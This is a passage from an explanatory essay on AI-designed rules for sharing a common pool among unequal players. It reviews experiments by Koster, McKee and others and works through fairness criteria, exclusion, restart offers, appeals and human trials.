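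A readable approximation may be least accurate for the people an audit is meant to protect. On networks where everyone had four neighbours, the simpler rule's shares differed from the planner's by an average of 0.7 percentage points per player, but in the poorest pools the difference was 7 points, about a third of the average share. A designer who plans to use the neural network should audit its decisions as well as those of the simplified version.

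### What the simulated network leaves out

Each of Oin and colleagues' players looks at a random neighbour and copies its strategy with a probability that depends on both players' payoffs. If the neighbour earned 5 units more, the probability is 99 percent. These players never resent a rule, leave the game or misreport what they have.

They also can't choose their neighbours. *Inequality and cooperation in social networks* (Melamed, Simpson and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 1,080 participants cooperated more with wealthier partners and tended to seek them out. If players could choose this way, a poor player under the degree-based rule could lose neighbours as well as income. Losing neighbours would lower its fixed needs and might move it into a more protected category, but would also leave it fewer pools to draw on.

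*Coordination of network heterogeneity and individual preferences promotes collective fairness* describes an experiment in which people made and responded to offers on a network. Offers were fairest when participants with a strong preference for fairness held the influential positions, so a player's number of neighbours is not enough to predict how it will use its position.

Cooperation and equality look harder to combine in other theoretical work. Penn Today reports that Joshua Plotkin and colleagues found that cooperation tends to benefit well-connected people most, and that some ways of dividing the gains increase cooperation by concentrating wealth. Oin and colleagues found a rule that avoids much of this conflict in their own game, but it is still unclear whether it would do so with people.

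### Four criteria that can disagree

The fairness of treating central and peripheral players differently depends on the criterion used. The first criterion is equal treatment for equal effort. Falvey and colleagues cite the economist Robert Sugden for the idea that people who reciprocate give the same fraction of their endowment as others do. They also cite John Roemer and James Konow, whose theories accept inequalities that result from factors under a person's control. Shares by fraction are based on the same principle.

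Another criterion is that wrongful exclusions should be equally common among low- and high-capacity participants. Algorithmic fairness researchers use a similar standard, which *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) calls treatment equality. The philosopher John Rawls defended arrangements that make the worst-off as well off as possible. Finally, shares by amount follow the principle, which Falvey and colleagues also trace to Konow, that people are entitled to returns in proportion to what they put in.

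These can conflict. Suppose a recording error hides one coin in 12 percent of contributions, and a rule excludes anyone recorded as giving less than 60 percent of their coins. The error makes a player who gives both of its 2 coins appear to have given half, so the rule excludes it, while a player who gives all 10 of its coins still appears to have given 90 percent and is not excluded. The rule treats equal recorded effort equally, but it wrongly excludes 12 percent of the poor players who gave everything and none of the rich ones.

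The designer could equalise these rates by letting players with 2 coins stay if the record shows only one. But the rule would then treat two players who appear to have made the same effort differently:

| Criterion | Recorded as giving 1 of 2 coins | Recorded as giving 5 of 10 coins |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment for equal effort | Exclude only if the other is excluded too | Exclude only if the other is excluded too |
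| Equal rates of wrongful exclusion | Keep | Exclude |
| Best outcome for the worst-off | Keep | Keep if its coins leave the poorest better off |
| Shares by amount | Pay one-fifth as much as the other | Pay five times as much as the other |

More accurate records would resolve the disagreement between the first two criteria, but not the disagreement with shares by amount.

People's choice of criterion depends partly on what they have. In an experiment by Falvey and colleagues, players dividing the fund among the others gave more weight to amounts when they were rich and to fractions when they were poor. *Three Barriers to Kantian Cooperation under Inequality* (2026) finds a similar conflict in theory, where unequal agents disagree about how to express the common contribution even when they choose the rule of giving that they would want everyone to follow.

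People with nothing to gain may be better placed to choose the fairness criterion. *Decision-makers self-servingly navigate the equality-efficiency trade-off of free partner choice* reports an experiment in which third parties were more likely to favour reducing inequality, while people with a stake preferred rules that benefited themselves. Before anyone sees the audit's results, a designer could ask either outsiders or participants who don't yet know their endowments to choose the criterion.

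### Building a criterion into training

Recent methods for training several agents together also require this choice. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out three objectives: the lowest expected return, a weighted sum that counts lower returns more heavily, and the product of all returns. If two agents earn 2 and 10, the product is 20. Adding 1 to the poorer agent's return raises the product by 10, while adding 1 to the richer agent's raises it by only 2. But if one agent earns nothing, the product is zero whatever the others earn.

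*α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) lets the designer adjust how much priority worse-off agents receive. In the standard α-fairness formula, an agent with expected return J has a weight of 1/J^α. If two agents have returns of 2 and 10, the poorer one counts the same as the richer one when α is 0, 5 times as much when α is 1, and 25 times as much when α is 2. As α grows, the objective gets closer to maximizing the return of the worst-off agent.

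A designer can also impose fairness as a constraint. *AdaFair-MARL* (2025) requires a fair division of work among unequal agents and adjusts the penalty for violations automatically during training. But an equal workload takes more effort for a slow agent than for a fast one, and the paper leaves the problem of matching tasks to skills for future work.

None of these methods distinguishes an agent that cannot contribute from one that refuses. *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare* (2026) instead gives extra weight to groups of people who share disadvantaged circumstances, so a free rider from an advantaged group would gain nothing from the weighting. The designer has to know everyone's circumstances, and some of the most important ones may not be on record.

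### Capacity that endowment does not show

Fixed needs are the simplest example. In the simulated society of *AIvilization v0* (2026), agents have to buy goods that restore their capacity to work, so they can't give away all of their income. An audit can subtract the cost of known needs from what a player has before calculating the share given. The player who has 10 coins, spends 8 on medicine and gives 2 then scores 100 percent instead of 20.

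Skill and speed are harder to observe. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) trained a planner to tax four agents when it could not observe their house-building skill. The planner achieved much greater equality than a standard reinforcement learning planner, with similar productivity. This suggests that a planner can do well without direct information about skill, but a good total score doesn't guarantee that it treated the least skilled agent fairly.

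Position can matter even when everyone has the same endowment and skill. Borah gave one agent the power to take whatever remained in the pool. In the harshest version of the game, this reduced the equality of payoffs by an average of 20.5 percent across six of the language models tested. The drop varied widely between models. It was 45 percent for GPT-4o-mini, whose dominant agents took almost everything, and 4 percent for o3, whose dominant agents took about a fifth.

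When AI agents act for people, the quality of the model is a form of capacity. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites early evidence that less capable agents predictably lose when they negotiate with stronger ones. It discusses a proposal to restrict agents to dealing with others of similar ability. This would protect weak agents from strong ones, but it could cut them off from the most productive partners.

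*Partner choice in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality* (Research Communities by Springer Nature) describes a similar result in an experiment with people. When participants could choose their partners, they paired up with people similar to themselves. Those with high endowments and productivity benefited, while those with low endowments and productivity earned significantly less than with assigned partners.

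To look for hidden limits, the designer could give randomly chosen participants extra coins, more time or a better position for a few rounds and see whether their contributions rise. People who had been unable to give more should then contribute more, although a free rider who recognised the test could do the same.

### When exemptions reward hiding

A common objection to making allowances for low capacity is that people will pretend to have less than they do. The incentive can be strong. Take the group with endowments of 10, 2, 2 and 2 again, and suppose that the poor players give everything and the rule pays by the fraction of the declared endowment:

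| What the rich player does | Rich player ends with | Each poor player ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Declares 10 and gives 10 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Declares 10 and gives 2 | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Declares 10 and gives nothing | 10 | 3.2 |
| Declares 2 and gives 2 | 11.2 | 3.2 |

Hiding 8 coins earns the rich player more than free riding openly, and the player still counts as one of the most generous members of the group under the rule. If inspectors caught the lie one time in ten, the penalty would have to exceed 12 coins to make hiding worse than open free riding, which is more than the player has. The penalty would also ruin an honest player with 2 coins who was wrongly accused.

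The designer may not need to ask about endowments. Suppose the rule pays 11.5 coins to a player who gives 10 and divides the rest of the fund equally among the others who give at least 2. The rich player then does best by giving everything, and each poor player ends with 4.7 coins. Under shares by fraction, each poor player would get 6.4 coins if the rich player were honest and gave everything, but 3.2 if it hid its coins. The designer still has to know what endowments are possible, and the rich player gets more than twice as much as anyone else.

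Economists call this approach screening, because people reveal their situation by what they choose. It doesn't always help. *Filling Positions Without Transfers* (2026) considers applicants who would exaggerate their alternatives to get a better position, and shows how a choice between a safe lottery and a risky one could separate them. But in its examples, the designer does just as well by offering everyone the same lottery. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025) likewise offers all agents the same simple contract. The agents' differences are private, but they have no need to report them and so nothing to lie about.

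The other participants may know who is short of money and who is pretending to be. Falvey and colleagues tested the Galbraith Mechanism, which uses that knowledge by having each player propose how to divide the fund among the others, with no say over its own share. Players contributed more than they did under equal shares, and where the mechanism raised the group's earnings, it also reduced inequality. But because richer players gave more weight to the amount contributed, a poor participant in a mostly rich group could still get too little credit for giving everything it had.

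## Softening a harsh rule and testing it with people

If an audit shows that a rule is too harsh, the designer can limit how long exclusion lasts, give returning players more to start with, judge contributions as a fraction of what each player has, guarantee everyone a minimum, or share more equally when the resource is plentiful. All of these changes also help free riders, which weakens the threat that keeps others contributing. The 200-unit common pool in Koster and colleagues' experiments is useful for comparing these drawbacks, because a free rider's gain can be calculated from its formulas.

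### Time limits and restart offers

A time limit does nothing by itself under proportional sharing, because a defector's last return is still zero when the time runs out. The designer also has to add a restart offer, and it can't be too small. While the pool is below its maximum, proportional sharing offers each player 1.4 times what it last returned. A player who restarts with 2 units and returns both is offered 2.8, but players can return only whole units, so it can never return more than 2. A player who restarts with 3 units can climb if it returns as much as it can each round. A player who returns about 80 percent of each offer stays at 5 units if it starts there, but can climb from 15 to 50 in about 11 rounds.

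The cost is that a defector can keep the restart offer too. If the offer is s units and comes after k missed rounds, someone who keeps it every time collects s units every k + 1 rounds. A cooperator in a full pool can keep about 14 units a round, so serial defection doesn't pay if

s < 14(k + 1)

Exclusion has to last at least three rounds when restart offers are 50 units, but one round is enough when they are 25. A designer can therefore shorten exclusion by making the restart offer smaller, as long as it is large enough to build back up from.

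Shortening exclusion may also weaken its effect on cooperation. In Solda and Villeval's experiment, excluded members cooperated more when they returned after three periods than after one, but only when the group had not chosen the length. Kittel and Neuhofer point out that, in theory, the length won't affect contributions when members must pay to vote for a sanction, because selfish members would never carry out the threat. A planner pays nothing to exclude someone, so its threat is credible and the length should matter.

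Very long exclusions may still be a poor deterrent. Solda and Villeval reviewed research on prison sentences and found little conclusive evidence that longer sentences reduce reoffending. In one Italian study they describe, the threat of a longer sentence deterred reoffending more, but it had less effect on prisoners who had already served longer.

### Scaling sanctions to relative contribution

Judging players by the fraction they return makes recovery much faster. Someone who returns 4 of 5 units scores the same as someone who returns 40 of 50, so both receive the same next offer. However, when Koster and colleagues paid people by fraction in the voting experiment, richer players had less reason to give.

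A common pool creates another problem because the rule sets how much each player has available to give. A defector could keep 50 units, receive a restart offer of 1 unit, return it, and score 100 percent. It could then keep another large offer and repeat the cycle, averaging about 25 units a round.

The designer could prevent this by dividing everything a player returned over the last five rounds by everything it received. The defector's score would then be 1/51, or 2 percent. It would stay low until the 50 units dropped out of the five-round record, so the sanction would have a time limit.

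### A guaranteed minimum

A minimum offer keeps everyone in the game, but the other players have to pay for it. Suppose one player never returns anything, and the other three return just enough to keep the pool full:

| Minimum offer, which the free rider keeps | Fraction the others must return | What each of the others keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 19 |
| 3 | 73% | 18 |
| 10 | 75% | 16 |
| 25 | 82% | 11 |

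A minimum of 3 units would be enough for a determined player to rebuild from, and it would take only 1 unit from each of the others. With a minimum above about 14 units, a free rider would do better than the players supporting it. The mixed rule in Koster and colleagues' first experiment guaranteed 25 units from a full pool, and only 30 percent of its games lasted, half as many as under proportional sharing. They did not test a smaller minimum, which looks much more promising.

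A fixed minimum also takes a larger share of the pool as the pool shrinks. Ten units is 5 percent of a full pool but 20 percent of a pool of 50, and the other players would then have to return 89 percent to stop it from shrinking further. A minimum set as a percentage of the pool avoids this, but may become too small to let an excluded player recover.

### Equality that grows with the pool

Koster and colleagues designed a simplified rule to imitate their learned planner, which shared more equally when the pool was fuller. They used the same formula as for the mixed rule, but let the weight on equal shares depend on the size of the pool, R:

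w = (R/200)^22

The high exponent keeps the rule close to proportional sharing until the pool is almost full:

| Pool | Weight on equal shares | Offer to a player who returned nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 151 | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 169 | 2.5% | 1.0 |
| 180 | 10% | 4.4 |
| 190 | 32% | 15 |
| 200 | 100% | 50 |

A player who returned nothing can take part again once the pool reaches about 169, when its offer reaches 1 unit.

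Koster and colleagues tried a wide range of exponents on virtual players and chose the one that produced the most surplus. Lower exponents share more equally at every pool size, but in simulation, rules that became equal too early made restart offers too small for excluded players to take part properly.

The formula explains why. Suppose three players return 80 percent of their offers and the fourth never returns anything. The pool stops growing when the free rider takes all the growth that the others produce, which happens at 11 percent of the pool whatever the exponent. A rule that shares early reaches that point while the pool is still small:

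| Exponent | Average pool in the long run | Average offer to the free rider |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 7 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 86 | 9 |
| 22 | 189 | 20 |

A very high exponent would delay readmission too long. With an exponent of 100, the pool would have to reach about 192 before the offer reached 1 unit.

The cost in deterrence depends on how generous the other players are. The formula gives these long-run averages for a player who never returns anything:

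| Fraction the other three return | Free rider keeps per round | It would keep by matching them |
|---|---|---|
| 72% | 1.4 | 14 |
| 75% | 9 | 12.5 |
| 80% | 20 | 10 |

The rule penalizes free riding heavily in a group that is barely sustaining the pool, but rewards it in a generous one.

How long a player is excluded also depends on how much the others return. A player that keeps everything in the first round misses one round if the others return 80 percent, but about twenty if they return 72 percent, and it can do nothing to shorten the wait. A designer who uses this rule should consider adding a time limit and a restart offer.

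### How people did under the simplified rule

In Experiment 2, 480 people played in 120 groups under proportional sharing, the learned planner or the simplified rule. Koster and colleagues report the results as rank tests. For groups of this size, the test statistics can be converted into the chance that a random game under one rule does better than a random game under another, where 50 percent means no difference:

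| Comparison | Higher surplus | More active players | Lower Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified rule against proportional sharing | 66% | 69% | 77% |
| Learned planner against proportional sharing | 69% | 72% | not reported |
| Simplified rule against learned planner | no reliable difference | not reported | 74% |

The simplified rule produced about as much surplus as the planner and left people more equal. Simulations with the virtual players had predicted this, although their training data included no games under that rule.

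For Experiment 3, Koster and colleagues trained new virtual players on 990 games, including games under the planner and the simplified rule, and used these players to train a new planner. They then tested the new planner and the simplified rule with 80 groups each. When a group under the new planner was compared with one under the simplified rule, the new planner's group had the higher surplus about 61 percent of the time, but the simplified rule's group had the lower Gini coefficient 76 percent of the time. Experiment 2 had only 40 groups per rule, usually too few to detect a surplus difference of this size, so it may have missed a similar one between the first planner and the simplified rule.

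Participants in both experiments rated the rule they had just played under. They judged the simplified rule fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and were more willing to play under it again. However, Koster and colleagues also explained that rule better. They told participants that it would share with everyone when the pool was large and favour those who gave most when the pool was small, but deliberately told the planner's groups only that their rule aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. The ratings therefore don't show whether participants preferred the simplified rule itself or preferred knowing what the rule was.

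The explanation of proportional sharing was also incomplete. Players were told that their offers would be proportional to what they had last returned, but they were not explicitly told that returning nothing once would exclude them for good. Some of that rule's poor results may be due to a mistake that a clear warning would have prevented.

Experiment 4 tested whether the results would hold as people gained experience. Groups played three games in a row under either the new planner or proportional sharing. Each game lasted at least 25 rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. The proportional groups also learned that the pool would last if everyone kept 29 percent of each offer. The planner's games had the higher surplus in about 64 percent of pairings in the first game, 82 percent in the second and 90 percent in the third. From the first game to the third,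 surplus rose under the planner and fell under proportional sharing.

This is good evidence that people do not learn to exploit the planner within three games. The experiment did not test the simplified rule, so it is still unclear whether people would learn to free ride under that rule when the pool is full. Each new game also restored the pool and readmitted everyone, so exclusion never carried over from one game to the next.

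### Keeping defectors connected to cooperators

A planner can also influence cooperation by changing who interacts with whom. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) had groups of 16 people play a 15-round game. Players were linked in a network, and each round they chose whether to cooperate with all their neighbours or none. Cooperating cost $0.05 per neighbour and gave each neighbour $0.10. After each round, a planner recommended links to add or remove, and the players involved could accept or refuse.

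The researchers compared four kinds of planner with 768 people in 48 groups. About 70 percent of players cooperated at the start:

| Planner | Players cooperating in the last round |
|---|---|
| Never recommended changes | 42.8% |
| Recommended random changes | 57.0% |
| Separated cooperators from defectors | 61.2% |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 77.7% |

The learned planner almost always recommended links between cooperators and tried to break links between defectors. It recommended links between cooperators and defectors more often early in the game than later. The average defector received 1.4 recommendations per round to link with a cooperator in the first four rounds and 0.9 in the last four. Defectors ended up with few links, almost all to cooperators, while cooperators had many more.

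Under this planner, defectors never earned less than cooperators on average, so people cannot have cooperated only because it paid better. McKee and colleagues suggest that fairness and conformity also mattered. Softening a rule can therefore weaken its financial threat somewhat without causing cooperation to collapse.

To check that this approach explained the result, the researchers wrote a simple planner that imitated it. The planner's chance of recommending that a cooperator and a defector break their link rose from 4.8 percent in the first round to 72.2 percent in the last. Cooperation increased about as much as under the neural network. It fell under two other planners that created a similar or greater number of links without regard to who was cooperating, so the number of links alone was not enough to increase cooperation.

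Everyone in this game could choose to cooperate, so the experiment doesn't show what the planner would do with people who could not. It might move them to small neighbourhoods at the edge of the network, where they would still receive benefits but have fewer partners.

### What virtual players can't predict

Most of these planners trained on virtual players, which learn least about the people who were rarest in the data, such as someone who has been excluded for 20 rounds. People who are receiving nothing make no choices for a virtual player to imitate. The only useful examples come after readmission, and proportional sharing never readmits anyone. Koster and colleagues' first training data must therefore have included few people returning after a long exclusion, and most of those probably came from games under the prototype planner.

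The virtual players' memory doesn't solve this problem. A network can store the fact that someone received nothing for 20 rounds, but without enough examples it can't learn whether that person will return more than before, keep everything or quit. The planner may then learn to rely on a response that real people don't give.

Accurate predictions for whole groups can hide such errors. Koster and colleagues' virtual players predicted group results well, but few people in those games would have been readmitted after a long exclusion. A designer should compare predicted and actual returns in the first round after readmission, separately for short and long exclusions. If the data include only a few long exclusions, the designer needs to run more experiments before letting the rule impose them.

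McKee and colleagues used much simpler simulated players. After the first round, these players' choices depended only on their current neighbourhood and a fixed disposition, so one who had spent ten rounds alone would behave the same as one who had always had neighbours. The planner still worked with people, so even crude simulated players can be good enough for raising average cooperation. But that result is little evidence about whether they can predict how isolation changes someone.

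Language models are a tempting way to fill these gaps, because a designer can simply tell one that it has been excluded for 20 rounds. The evidence is mixed:

- In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026), simulated players did not reproduce the lasting cooperation that people show when they can punish one another.
- In one game in *General Social Agents* (2025), AI agents differed from people by an average of 26 percentage points in how often they chose each option. Tuning them reduced the error by about a fifth.
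- *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) reports simulated auctions that cost under $400, compared with about $15,000 for a similar human study, but warns that the effects of a design change still need testing with people.

Simulated players are useful for finding rules worth testing and rejecting those that fail even in simulation, but they can't show that a rule is safe for people who have been excluded.

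### What a human trial should include

A trial should explain every rule in the same detail, including what leads to exclusion and how a player can return. To find out how much the explanation matters, the designer could tell some groups only the rule's goal. That would show whether people preferred the simplified rule because of how it works or because of how it was explained.

Testing also needs to include people who find the game difficult. McKee and colleagues admitted only the 74 percent who passed a test on the instructions. This makes sense when studying cooperation, but a rule used in practice will also apply to people who misunderstand it. They may be more likely to trigger exclusion by mistake.

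New experiments should include some players who have less to give. In all four of Koster and colleagues' experiments, everyone received the same first offer and had no expenses. Suppose a player must spend 20 units each round, and the pool is low enough that the simplified rule is almost proportional. If the player has just returned 30 units, their next three offers are about 42, 31 and 14, even though they return everything they can. The last offer doesn't cover their expenses, so they return nothing and are shut out. Under proportional sharing, this will eventually happen to anyone who has to spend more than 29 percent of each offer.

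The designer can use repeated games to see whether people learn to exploit the rule or come to trust it. In some groups, exclusion should carry over from one game to the next, so that the trial includes people who have been excluded for a long time. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that strategic players may be able to disrupt a learned rule, and that people may try to influence the rule if they know their behaviour will be used for training. The designer could pay some participants extra for finding ways to beat the rule.

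Excluded players also need a way to appeal, for example if they ran out of time or had nothing to give. But successful dishonest appeals weaken deterrence. Suppose a defector keeps 50 units and faces three rounds of exclusion. If its appeal succeeds, it returns at once and keeps 14 units in each of those rounds. Its expected total is 50 + 42q, where q is the chance that a dishonest appeal succeeds. A cooperator would keep 56 units over the four rounds, so defecting yields more if q is above 1/7, or about 14 percent.

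If exclusion lasts five rounds, defection remains unprofitable as long as no more than 49 percent of dishonest appeals succeed. A designer could therefore combine a longer exclusion with a more lenient appeal process. But honest players who fail to appeal, or whose appeals are wrongly rejected, would be excluded for longer. The trial should record how many people appeal, how often the decision is right, and whether players with little to give appeal as often as others.

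### Tests outside the laboratory

There appear to be no published field tests from 2025 or 2026 of a learned rule that excludes people from a shared resource. Koster and colleagues recruited all their participants online in the UK and the US, and they caution that their results may not carry over to other populations or more complex settings. Oin and colleagues' 2026 work on sharing more equally as resources grow used only simulated players.

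Tacchetti and colleagues report in their 2025 review that researchers in the field do not consider AI-designed mechanisms ready for real use, especially where they affect wealth or public health. Koster and colleagues suggest starting where mistakes would do little harm, such as managing queues in an amusement park or rewarding contributions to an online community. A field trial in such a setting could measure whether excluded people come back, which is hard to learn from a half-hour game.
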